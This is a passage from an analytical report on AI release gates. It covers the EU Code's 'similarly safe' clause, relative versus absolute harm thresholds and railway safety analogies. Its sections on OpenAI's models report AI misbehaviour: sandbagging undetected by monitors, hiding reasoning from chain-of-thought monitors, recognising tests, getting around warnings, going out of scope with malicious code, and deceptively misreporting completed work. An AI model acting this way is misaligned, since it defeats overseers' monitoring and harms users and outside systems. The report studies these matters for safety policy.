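The Code gives no number for a "negligible margin of error", and the phrase has at least two possible meanings. One is that the difference between the scores is too small to be statistically significant. Suppose the reference model gets 60% on a test with 200 questions and the candidate gets 64%. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −5.5 to +13.5 points. The increase isn't significant, so the candidate would pass, although it could be up to 13.5 points more capable.

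The phrase could also mean that any real increase must be negligible. The developer would then have to choose a limit, such as 2 points, and show that the upper end of the interval is below it. If the models are equally capable and score differently on 10% of questions, a 90% chance of passing takes about 2,600 shared questions. This reading fits the text better, because the Code requires developers to allow for measurement errors. But a lightweight benchmark with a few hundred questions could not support such a claim.

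The safety margin makes the test stricter, whereas a non-inferiority margin makes it more lenient. If a developer treats an increase of 1 point as negligible but adds a safety margin of 3 points for uncertainty, the candidate must score at least 2 points below the reference. A new flagship model would rarely meet that requirement. The clause is better suited to smaller, cheaper models that a developer releases after fully assessing its flagship.

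The Code loosens the test again by letting developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. The developer decides what counts as minor or material, subject to review by the AI Office, so two developers with identical scores could reach different conclusions.

### Comparing capabilities instead of harm

The benchmarks in this test measure a model's capabilities, and the Code doesn't require a comparison of harm rates. Starting with capabilities makes sense because a model that lacks the knowledge to design a weapon can't help anyone build one, even if it never refuses a request. Safeguards are less dependable because users can get around them with jailbreaks or, if they have the model's parameters, remove them with further training.

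A capability test treats a safer model and a more harmful one alike if they have the same abilities. It can also prevent a model from qualifying as similarly safe to its predecessor even if it behaves much better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its own risk framework, OpenAI rated Sol's cyber capabilities "High" (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and Astra's "Critical". Astra could hardly qualify as similarly safe to Sol on cyber risk, even if it rarely misused those abilities. That seems right for a risk this severe, since a more capable model should get a new assessment even if it behaved well in earlier tests.

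Capability tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, where a model passes by deliberately underperforming, whereas the risk with harm tests is that a model recognises the test and behaves unusually well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to sandbag, seems able to do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. A developer can also make a candidate underperform by mistake, by giving it poor tools or too little time. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

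### What a developer gains by passing

The EU code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators before release and to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Neither requirement applies to a similarly safe or safer model.

Developers must normally update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip these updates if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk they have identified. They must still update the report if something undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, such as a serious incident or a material change in its abilities.

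A developer whose model passes the comparison must still identify risks, apply suitable safeguards and send the AI Office a report, and the model's risk must still be acceptable. The main loss is outside scrutiny, which is serious because outsiders are most likely to find a fault that the developer's own tests missed.

Passing also removes the duty to publish a summary of the report. The AI Office sees the developer's justification, but the public may never learn that a company used the clause or what margin it chose. The European Commission says that signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could help by agreeing on a number for "negligible", or at least by requiring developers to state the one they used.

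### Can a similarly safe model become the next reference?

Suppose model A has had a full assessment and model B qualifies by comparison with A. If B could then serve as the reference for model C, and C for the next model, small increases in capability could add up, as they do with a rolling reference, with no outside evaluation after A's.

The Code seems to prevent this by requiring a full assessment of every new reference model. B skipped the independent evaluation, so on a strict reading it hasn't completed the full process and can't be a reference. Appendix 2 supports this reading, since it describes exempted models as having skipped or reduced "parts of" the full process. C would therefore have to be compared with A or have its own full assessment.

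On a looser reading, B has completed everything the Code required of it after exemptions. The chain would then be possible, but each model's risks would still have to be acceptable under the developer's fixed tiers. This limits the harm if the developer's evaluations are sound and it doesn't loosen its tiers. The AI Office could settle the question by stating that an exempted model can never be a reference.

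Safety can decline even under the strict reading. A full assessment of B shows only that its risks are acceptable, so B could be riskier than A and still become the reference for C. The fixed standard would have allowed that decline, though, and independent evaluators would normally have had a chance to examine B.

### The exception for older models

Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can be reference models without a full assessment under the Code. When the Code came out, the experts who led drafting of the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's copy includes their statement.

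The exception saves developers from reassessing old models, and its risk is limited in time. No new models can join this group, so the exception can't produce an endless chain by itself. Developers also can't use it to avoid fully assessing today's flagship models, because a candidate must be no more capable than the old model.

A developer can choose which of its old models to use as the reference. The Code doesn't require the safest, so the developer could pick the one with the highest capability scores even if several others were safer. For these older models, the Code relies mostly on the condition that there are no reasonable grounds for concern, instead of a full assessment. An old model that nobody has tested thoroughly might meet that condition for lack of evidence.

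Under the Code, a model's status depends on its reference's. Suppose model B relied on model A as its reference, and someone later shows that A can help with a biological attack in a way its developer had missed, so A is no longer a safe reference model. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for B or complete all the steps it skipped for B. This is a useful protection against a failure of the constancy assumption. In an ordinary release gate, B's approval would stand even if A turned out to be dangerous.

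Six months is a long time for a widely used model. The developer must act sooner if B's own risks are unacceptable, but the outside evaluation that might show this could still be months away.

### OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with its major releases. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it compares the model mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
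|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tasks, with OpenAI's default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These tests were deliberately difficult, except for the coding tasks, which came from OpenAI staff's real use of the company's coding agent. For each task, both models continued the same earlier conversation, while another language model simulated software tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Serious misbehaviour means a rating of 3 or more, given for actions such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

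This paired comparison is large enough to give a fairly precise result. The card doesn't give the number of tasks in which both models were flagged. If there were none, the 95% interval for the difference of −0.07 percentage points would run from about −0.11 to −0.03. Any overlap would make the interval narrower. On this measure, Astra would pass both a superiority test and a non-inferiority test.

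But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and during its work. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught every serious case from Sol but only 47% of those from Astra, the two models would be equally harmful. The improvement is probably real if the monitor catches Astra's misbehaviour nearly as well as Sol's, but unequal detection of this kind can reverse a comparison.

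Astra also mentioned that it might be being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage, found such high rates of test recognition that it did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

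### Prompts chosen because older models failed

OpenAI built some of its standard safety tests from difficult conversations that its existing models hadn't handled well. This is a reasonable way to check whether known problems have improved, but it can bias a comparison with an older model.

Suppose an older model and a newer one each give harmful answers to 2,000 of 100,000 requests, and 1,000 of those requests are the same for both. The models are equally harmful, but if the developer tests them only on the 2,000 requests that the older model failed, the older model fails all of them and the newer one fails only half. The newer model seems twice as safe because the test leaves out the 1,000 requests that only it fails.

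Something similar could affect the jailbreak results. OpenAI says that Sol's lower refusal rates are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. To check whether Astra's improvement carries over to new attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. That guards against overfitting, but a release gate would also need prompts developed against Astra. OpenAI ran new automated attacks on Astra before release, but a fair comparison would require equal effort against both models.

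### No margins, and few intervals

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but its table of results for office tasks has none. OpenAI doesn't say how much worsening it would tolerate on either test. The critic thezvi had already complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot of what Anthropic includes in its own.

Without a margin, a small worsening can pass as no worsening. Astra did worse than Sol on one image test covering hateful content, and OpenAI describes the regression as "not statistically significant". A regression check uses the same reasoning. Astra might well be non-inferior to Sol on this test, but the card's statement doesn't establish that.

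In the coding simulation, Astra had fewer flags overall but was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The card's account of the results gives no figure for this increase. With a separate test for each category, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the increase was tolerable.

The choice of reference matters too. With OpenAI's default instructions, the office tasks produced these rates of unwanted outcomes for Astra and two models from the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and the cheaper Terra:

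| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

Astra leaks data about half as often as Sol, but only slightly less often than Terra. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether Astra is non-inferior to Terra on leaks. Sol is the natural comparison for users moving from one flagship to the next, but Terra is the better reference for judging what level of safety OpenAI can already achieve.

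OpenAI's tests and graders change, so it warns readers against comparing new scores with those in old system cards and provides updated scores for the earlier models. These scores may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released, so the reference in the table is not always the exact model that OpenAI originally approved.

### A worsening that OpenAI accepted

The clearest decline from Sol to Astra was in monitorability, which is how easily people or automated monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought and could do more complex work without writing any reasoning. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

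OpenAI released Astra anyway. Its main explanation was that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use of Astra with software tools. The company regards a model's behaviour as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an additional layer.

A model that misbehaves less often can be safer overall even if each instance is harder to detect. But a gate that tested misbehavior and monitorability separately would not allow this tradeoff. If OpenAI had required non-inferiority on monitorability, Astra would probably have failed. The tradeoff is also hard to check, because some of the evidence that Astra behaves better comes from monitors that read its chain of thought. Tests based only on Astra's actions, such as whether it attacked a planted target, are therefore more persuasive.

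One outside evaluation suggested the opposite, even on behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, including by trying to insert malicious code into unrelated open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, it went out of scope in 2 of 500.

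OpenAI's card summarises these findings without giving a rate for Sol. AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5 to carry out such attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests were simulated, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might act differently on a real network. Still, an outside evaluator found that Astra did worse in one test, while OpenAI's own tests mostly showed large improvements. This is a reason to be cautious about the EU clause, which drops the requirement for outside evaluation when a developer's own comparison is favourable.

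### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The public explanation comes mostly from remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to the *Wall Street Journal*. The explanation includes both a comparison with an earlier model and an apparently fixed standard.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. But Jain explained the decision in terms of a standard, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

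Neither statement establishes what the bar was, which could have been a fixed failure rate, the earlier model's failure rate, or a judgement based on several tests. Jain's remarks include no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and no margin. At most, they show that OpenAI described the decision as a failure to meet a standard and that a comparison with an earlier model was part of the evidence.

A release the next day provides another clue. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives these results for two safety tests:

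| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is far safer than its predecessor on both tests but less safe than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI required every new model to match the safest one it had released, it would probably have blocked GPT-6.1 Sol. The results are consistent with OpenAI comparing each model with the previous one in its product line, using a fixed limit that GPT-6.1 Sol met, or setting a stricter limit for more capable models.

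In the announcement quoted by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than GPT-6 Sol on several tests. It also reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automated safety reviewer in these tests. Zero failures for all three models would be strong evidence of similar safety in a large test but weak evidence in a small one.

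GPT-6.1 Sol also shows how the EU's comparison of capabilities could miss a difference in harm. Suppose OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as its safe reference model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.1 points below Astra on one computer-use benchmark, which would count in its favor in a comparison of capabilities. Yet it failed the safety stress test almost twice as often as Astra. Under the condition about known differences, OpenAI would have to consider this result and decide whether the difference materially increased a systemic risk.

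OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra resembled a non-inferiority gate in one respect. The model was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that this improvement did not outweigh the problems with scope and communication. The persistence that makes an agent more useful can also make it carry on when it should stop and ask.

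Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers new versions of both Astra and Sol.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Developers can also compare a candidate with models that other companies have released. Under the EU code's security rules, developers must normally protect a model's parameters from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

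The exemption is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is weaker than one available for free. The argument is strong here because the free model is easy to get and nobody can withdraw it. The exemption does not remove the duty to apply safety measures.

However, the exemption is worded more loosely than Appendix 2. The open-weight model doesn't have to be a safe reference model, and its developer doesn't have to have signed the Code, so a single powerful release from any company could exempt many other models. The Code also refers to "capabilities" in general, without requiring a comparison for each risk. A model could be weaker than an open-weight model at most things but better at biology, and its theft would then add to the risk. A developer should claim the exemption only if its model is inferior on every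 dangerous capability.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, deals with a rival that releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
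- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 61% and still meet the requirement. Successful attacks would rise from 1 in 100 to 39 in 100. Most of the protection has to come from the judgement about overall risk, which is a non-inferiority test with no stated margin.

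Anthropic's policy also refers to competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Unlike OpenAI's condition, this one depends on how close rivals are rather than how careless they have been, so it could apply even if every rival had good safeguards.

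Both companies have signed the EU code, which allows developers to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The code makes no exception to this requirement for competition, but developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so a competitor clause could still influence the decision.

### Marginal risk and industry-wide drift

The argument for considering marginal risk is that safeguards have drawbacks and achieve little if the danger is already widespread. If an open-weight model gives accurate instructions for a cyberattack, another developer's refusal to provide them will inconvenience security researchers, while attackers will use the open model. A careful developer that withdraws its products might also lose users and influence to less careful ones, which could leave the world worse off.

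This argument depends on the two models being close substitutes. An attacker may find one much easier to use, or may need abilities that only the newer one has. The release of an open-weight model changes the situation permanently, but a rival may offer its model only through its own website, where it can later add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that lowered its own safeguards in response to the rival's release should then restore them.

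Small increases in risk also compound when many developers reason this way. If ten developers each release a model that increases the total risk from AI by 5%, and each considers this too small to matter, the total ends up about 63% higher. This is biocreep across an industry, because each release is compared with a current level of risk that earlier releases have already raised. No company has released a model much worse than what already existed, and each can truthfully say that holding back alone would have made little difference.

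OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits one form of this drift. If every developer followed it, none could respond to a careless release with a more careless one. But the least careful company would still set the minimum for everyone else, and a newcomer with weaker safeguards would lower it. The requirement also works only if developers can measure each other's safeguards accurately, which is difficult for closed models.

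Developers could instead measure marginal risk against a fixed baseline, such as the risk from all models available in July 2025. Later releases would then count towards the increase rather than becoming part of the baseline. Developers would need to agree on how to measure the total risk and how to divide the permitted increase between them. Until they do, a developer can use marginal risk to explain why a particular safeguard achieves little, but it should publish its estimate of the added risk, including the effect of rivals making the same argument.

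## Relative gates and fixed absolute thresholds compared

Suppose a relative gate allows a new model's harm rate to exceed the reference model's by up to 1 percentage point, and an absolute threshold limits the harm rate to 3%. The table shows how both rules work with reference models whose harm rates are 8% and 0.5%, assuming the tests are large enough to give the right answer.

| Case | Reference model | Candidate | Relative gate | Absolute threshold |
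|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2.5% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 8% | 8.3% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 8% | 10% | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.6% | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | 0.5% | 2% | Fail | Pass |
| 7 | 0.5% | 4% | Fail | Fail |

The relative gate allows a harm rate of up to 9% when the reference model's rate is 8%, but only 1.5% when the reference model's rate is 0.5%. The two rules set the same limit when the reference model's rate is 2%. Above that rate the absolute threshold is stricter, and below it the relative gate is stricter.

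### Where each rule goes wrong

The candidate at 8.3% passes the relative gate only because its predecessor was almost as harmful. If releasing that predecessor was a mistake, the gate lets the developer repeat it. A developer with a reference at 8% also gets a limit six times as high as one with a reference at 0.5%, so a careless first release makes it easier for later releases to pass.

With the safer reference, a candidate at 2% fails, although well under the absolute limit of 3%. If 3% is safe enough, the relative gate has kept a more helpful model from users for no good reason. A new company could release the same candidate because it would have no earlier model to compare it with.

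The absolute threshold leads to a different mistake with the candidate at 5%. It blocks a model that would produce three eighths fewer harmful outputs than the one people are using. Blocking it makes sense only if the developer also withdraws or repairs the old model. A fixed limit applied only to new models can keep the more harmful one in use.

### The case for comparing with an earlier model

Developers rarely know how much real-world harm to expect from a given harm rate on a test suite. But after a reference model has been in use for a year, its developer has complaints, abuse reports and incident investigations. If the reference model had a harm rate of 2% on the suite and caused few serious incidents, a new model with the same rate will probably cause few as well, as long as its abilities and users are similar. The developer can conclude this without estimating how many injuries or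 thefts a 2% rate represents. Some measurement errors also cancel when both models take the same test.

Another argument for relative gates is that the public is already exposed to the reference model's risks. Replacing that model with an equally safe one leaves people no worse off, and blocking the replacement doesn't make them any safer.

However, people can live with a risk without agreeing to it. DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, reviewed the risk limits of many industries in a 2015 report for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It found that British and American regulators dislike the term "risk acceptance" because it implies that the people exposed have consented. Many people affected by a language model, such as the victims of a scam it helped to write, don't know that it played a part. A year without public protest is therefore weak evidence that the reference model was acceptable,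 especially for harms that are slow or hard to trace.

### Ten times the use

A relative gate compares harm rates, but the damage also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a candidate has exactly the same harm rate as the reference, but is so much more helpful that people use it ten times as much:

| | Reference model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month of the kind in the test suite | 1 million | 10 million |
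| Harm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful outputs per month | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The candidate passes the relative gate if the test uses enough prompts, but it adds 180,000 harmful outputs a month. It also passes the 3% absolute threshold, because both gates limit the harm rate rather than the number of harmful outputs. The candidate's harm rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the monthly total at 20,000.

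European transport regulators have dealt with growth in two ways, according to DNV GL. Railway law aims to maintain safety and improve it where reasonably practicable. Regulators measure this with accident rates, so the risk to each passenger stays level or falls, but total deaths can rise with traffic. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, instead aims to prevent any increase in the number of accidents that air traffic management causes. If flights double, the risk per flight has to halve. DNV GL calls this very demanding for a growing industry, especially since collisions tend to grow with the square of the traffic. The candidate in the example would be acceptable by the railway standard, but it would need a harm rate of 0.2% to meet the aviation standard.

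The railway standard is reasonable when the people at risk are also the people who benefit. If a model sometimes gives its users bad advice, ten times the use brings ten times the benefit as well as ten times the harm. A British committee on the transport of dangerous substances used similar reasoning when it allowed a larger total risk for a larger trade. But the victims of a cyberattack gain nothing from the model's wider use, so the aviation standard is more appropriate for harms to outsiders.

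It makes sense to give a developer no credit for drawing users away from a more dangerous rival, even if the switch reduces total harm. Suppose the additional 9 million requests would otherwise have gone to a model with a harm rate of 4%. That model would have produced 360,000 harmful outputs, while the candidate produces 180,000. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a French government guide for metros and trams, excludes the equivalent credit for attracting people away from the roads to a new line, on the grounds that it would inevitably make future lines less safe. In AI, a developer can seldom prove where its users came from, and the credit would be largest for developers with the most dangerous rivals.

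Even when harm rates are equal, each harmful output from the candidate can also do more damage. Suppose all the harmful outputs in the table are attack code, which works 10% of the time when the reference writes it and 50% when the candidate does. The reference then produces 2,000 working attacks a month and the candidate 100,000, fifty times as many. A judge that marks each output only as harmful or harmless would miss the part of this increase that comes from better code.

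### Abilities with no comparator

If the candidate can do something that no earlier model could, the reference has no meaningful harm rate for that task. For example, a developer can't compare how often two models make unauthorised purchases if the older one can't operate a web browser. Counting the older model's rate as zero would make the candidate's limit equal to the margin, which would then be an absolute threshold set without anyone judging whether that rate of harm is acceptable.

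AI companies mostly use fixed thresholds for dangerous new abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches one must normally add safeguards, so these thresholds don't directly limit how often a model produces harmful outputs.

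Some of these thresholds compare a model with a fixed baseline rather than with the company's previous model. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction uses a baseline without generative AI. Because the baseline is fixed, a model can't seem harmless just because it is compared with a recent predecessor. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent", for which a relative gate would be useless.

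### Weaknesses of absolute thresholds

The limit of 3% in this section is arbitrary, and a real one could be too. *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a conference paper on railway risk, makes this criticism of risk matrices, which are grids that classify risks by probability and severity. It points out that the people who use a matrix choose its limits themselves. DNV GL likewise traces most risk criteria to expert judgement and political compromise. A relative margin is just as much a judgement, but it covers only the change from the reference, whereas setting an absolute limit requires the harder decision of how much total harm is tolerable.

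A fixed limit also means little unless the test suite is specified. In the Chinese-language tests described earlier, the safest of the four models would meet a 3% limit on the plain queries, but all four would exceed it on the adversarial ones. Developers have many suites to choose from. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, cites a survey covering 144 safety evaluations. He considers safety testing much less mature than capability testing, and notes that many of the benchmarks target very specific problems or use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

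Whether a model passes an absolute limit depends on the judge as well as the suite. With the imperfect judge described earlier, a model with a true harm rate of 2% would fail a 3% limit, but halving the judge's false alarms would let the same model pass. Anyone who sets an absolute limit should specify the suite and the judge, and reset the limit when either changes.

An absolute threshold also allows safety to decline as long as the new model stays within the limit. A developer whose current model produces harmful outputs for 0.5% of requests could release one that does so for 2.9%. At 1 million requests a month, harmful outputs would rise from 5,000 to 29,000, and the release would still comply with the rule.

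British safety regulation reduces this problem by using two limits. In the framework that DNV GL describes, regulators permit risks above the upper limit only in exceptional circumstances, and normally require no further reduction of risks below the lower one. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, weighing the cost of each improvement against its benefit. If the limits were 3% and 0.3%, a candidate at 2% would fall between them. An earlier model at 0.5% would be strong evidence that the developer could do better, unless that model was safer only because it was less capable or refused too much.

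Despite these weaknesses, testing against an absolute threshold often takes fewer model runs, because the developer has to run only the candidate. A candidate with a true harm rate of 0.5% has a better than 90% chance of passing a 3% limit with about 300 prompts. With a true rate of 2%, it needs about 2,600 prompts for a 90% chance. Close to the limit, the number of prompts becomes prohibitive, reaching about 300,000 at 2.9%.

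### How railway engineers choose

Railway engineers have used relative and absolute standards side by side for years. The relative standard, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), requires a new system to be overall at least as good as the existing one. Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, links it to the comparison with a reference system in EU railway rules. French law calls its version GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "good". An earlier edition of STRMTG's guide says this requirement has applied to urban transport since a decree of May 2003.

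The EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the Commission amended in 2015. For each hazard, a company making a significant change to the railway can show that the risk is acceptable in three ways:

- follow a recognised code of practice;
- compare the new system with a similar reference system; or
- estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a criterion.

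The Commission does not rank the methods, and the independent body that checks the company's work cannot impose one. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, expects companies to use different methods for different hazards in the same project. STRMTG is more directive and requires companies to obey any binding technical regulations first. They can then follow recognised standards, compare the system with an existing one if no suitable standard applies, or analyse the risk explicitly. A new design with no reference system needs the explicit analysis.

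The comparison sets much stricter conditions on the reference than an ordinary relative gate does. Under the EU regulation, the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have functions, interfaces and operating conditions similar to those of the new system. STRMTG also requires at least two years of service without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety fault. It states that matching an unsatisfactory system can't justify putting a new one into operation. Under these conditions, a developer couldn't use the model at 8% as a reference if the approval limit was 3%.

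STRMTG also requires companies to identify every difference between current technical standards and those in force when the reference system entered service, and to correct or justify each one. The word "overall" in the principle's name allows some trade-offs, so a better device or stricter maintenance can make up for a weakness elsewhere. But a company can't offset a higher risk of derailments or fires with a lower risk of hitting individual pedestrians. DNV GL cautions that the principle doesn't guarantee improvement, because the result depends on which systems the company chooses to compare.

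The absolute criteria are narrow. If the failure of an electronic function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company can stop reducing the risk once it shows that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million operating hours. The regulation forbids using these numbers as targets for a whole national railway or for purely mechanical systems. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) explains that the railway is too complex and varied for a single overall criterion.

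Companies use the absolute targets mainly when they want other EU countries to accept their safety assessment. A comparison with a French metro may not persuade a regulator whose own metros are different, but a failure rate means the same thing everywhere. AI regulators might likewise prefer absolute thresholds, because they could apply one number to companies with very different earlier models.

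The absolute targets came partly from existing systems. Jovicic says that they correspond to current railway safety levels and resemble those in civil aviation. A comparison with existing safety can also change the target. A country can require a stricter target if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety, and a company can use a looser one for a specific hazard if it shows that the existing level will not fall.

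To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a billion hours, railway engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single device. ORR therefore doubts that service history alone can prove a highly reliable system safe. Engineers also compare the systems' designs, including backup components, and the quality of the development process. AI developers can't yet infer a language model's harm rate from its design with similar confidence, so they have to rely more on test results.

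### Rules that combine the two

A developer can combine the relative gate and the absolute threshold in several ways:

- **Pass both.** The candidate must be non-inferior to the reference and have a harm rate below 3%.
- **Absolute limit with a relative alarm.** The candidate must be below 3%. If it isn't also non-inferior, people outside the release team review it before a decision.
- **Relative gate with periodic absolute review.** Each candidate has to pass only the relative gate. Once a year, outside reviewers check the model in service against the 3% limit, and the developer must repair or withdraw a model that exceeds it.
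- **Tightening limit.** The limit starts at 3% and falls to twice the harm rate of the safest model so far, whenever that is lower. It never rises again.

They would have decided the seven cases as follows:

| Case | Reference and candidate | Pass both | Absolute limit, relative alarm | Relative gate, yearly review | Tightening limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% and 2.5% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
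| 2 | 8% and 5% | Block | Block | Release, then fail the review | Block |
| 3 | 8% and 8.3% | Block | Block | Release, then fail the review | Block |
| 4 | 8% and 10% | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| 5 | 0.5% and 0.6% | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 6 | 0.5% and 2% | Block | Outside review | Block | Block |
| 7 | 0.5% and 4% | Block | Block | Block | Block |

Requiring a candidate to pass both the relative and the absolute test is the safest simple rule, and the two tests can share prompts. If the candidate and the reference both have a harm rate of 2% and disagree on 2% of prompts, about 3,200 prompts give the candidate a 90% chance of passing both. The rule still blocks the improvement from 8% to 5%, so the developer needs a plan for the old model. It also lets the harm rate rise gradually to 3% if the reference changes with every release. A cumulative allowance would limit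 this rise.

The relative alarm suits milder harms, where the developer may have a good reason to accept a decline in safety. For example, reviewers might approve the candidate at 2% if they found that its predecessor had reached 0.5% by refusing thousands of harmless requests. But small increases, such as from 0.5% to 1.4% and then to 2.3%, can add up without setting off the alarm unless the developer compares every candidate with the model at 0.5%.

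A periodic review is useful when nobody has much confidence in the absolute limit. Reviewers can consider incidents and growth in use as well as the harm rate, and can change the limit if it was badly chosen. But a model that exceeds the limit can stay in service until the next review. If the candidate at 8.3% served 1 million requests a month for a year, it would produce about 636,000 more harmful outputs than a model at the 3% limit. Reviewing the reference before the first comparison would prevent this, as the railway rules do by requiring an acceptable reference system.

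A tightening limit protects improvements. Once a developer has released a model at 0.5%, the limit falls to 1% and stays there even if the next model is at 0.9%, whereas the limit under a rolling reference would rise. The French requirement to account for newer technical standards has a similar effect. But the limit applies only to one suite and judge, so a developer who changes either has to rerun the safest model to find the new limit. The limit also needs a floor. If the safest model had a harm rate of 0.01%, the next would have to stay below 0.02%, and an equally safe candidate would need more than 160,000 prompts for a 90% chance of showing that it does.

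If these rules limit only the harm rate, none of them would stop the candidate with ten times the use. A harm budget, which limits the total number of harmful outputs, would stop it. A budget of 30,000 a month allows a harm rate of 3% at 1 million requests but only 0.3% at 10 million, so the candidate at 2% would fail. For severe harms to people who don't use the model, a developer should require candidates to pass both the relative and absolute tests, and should set the absolute limit as a harm budget. If use grows faster than expected, the developer has to restrict access or improve the model.
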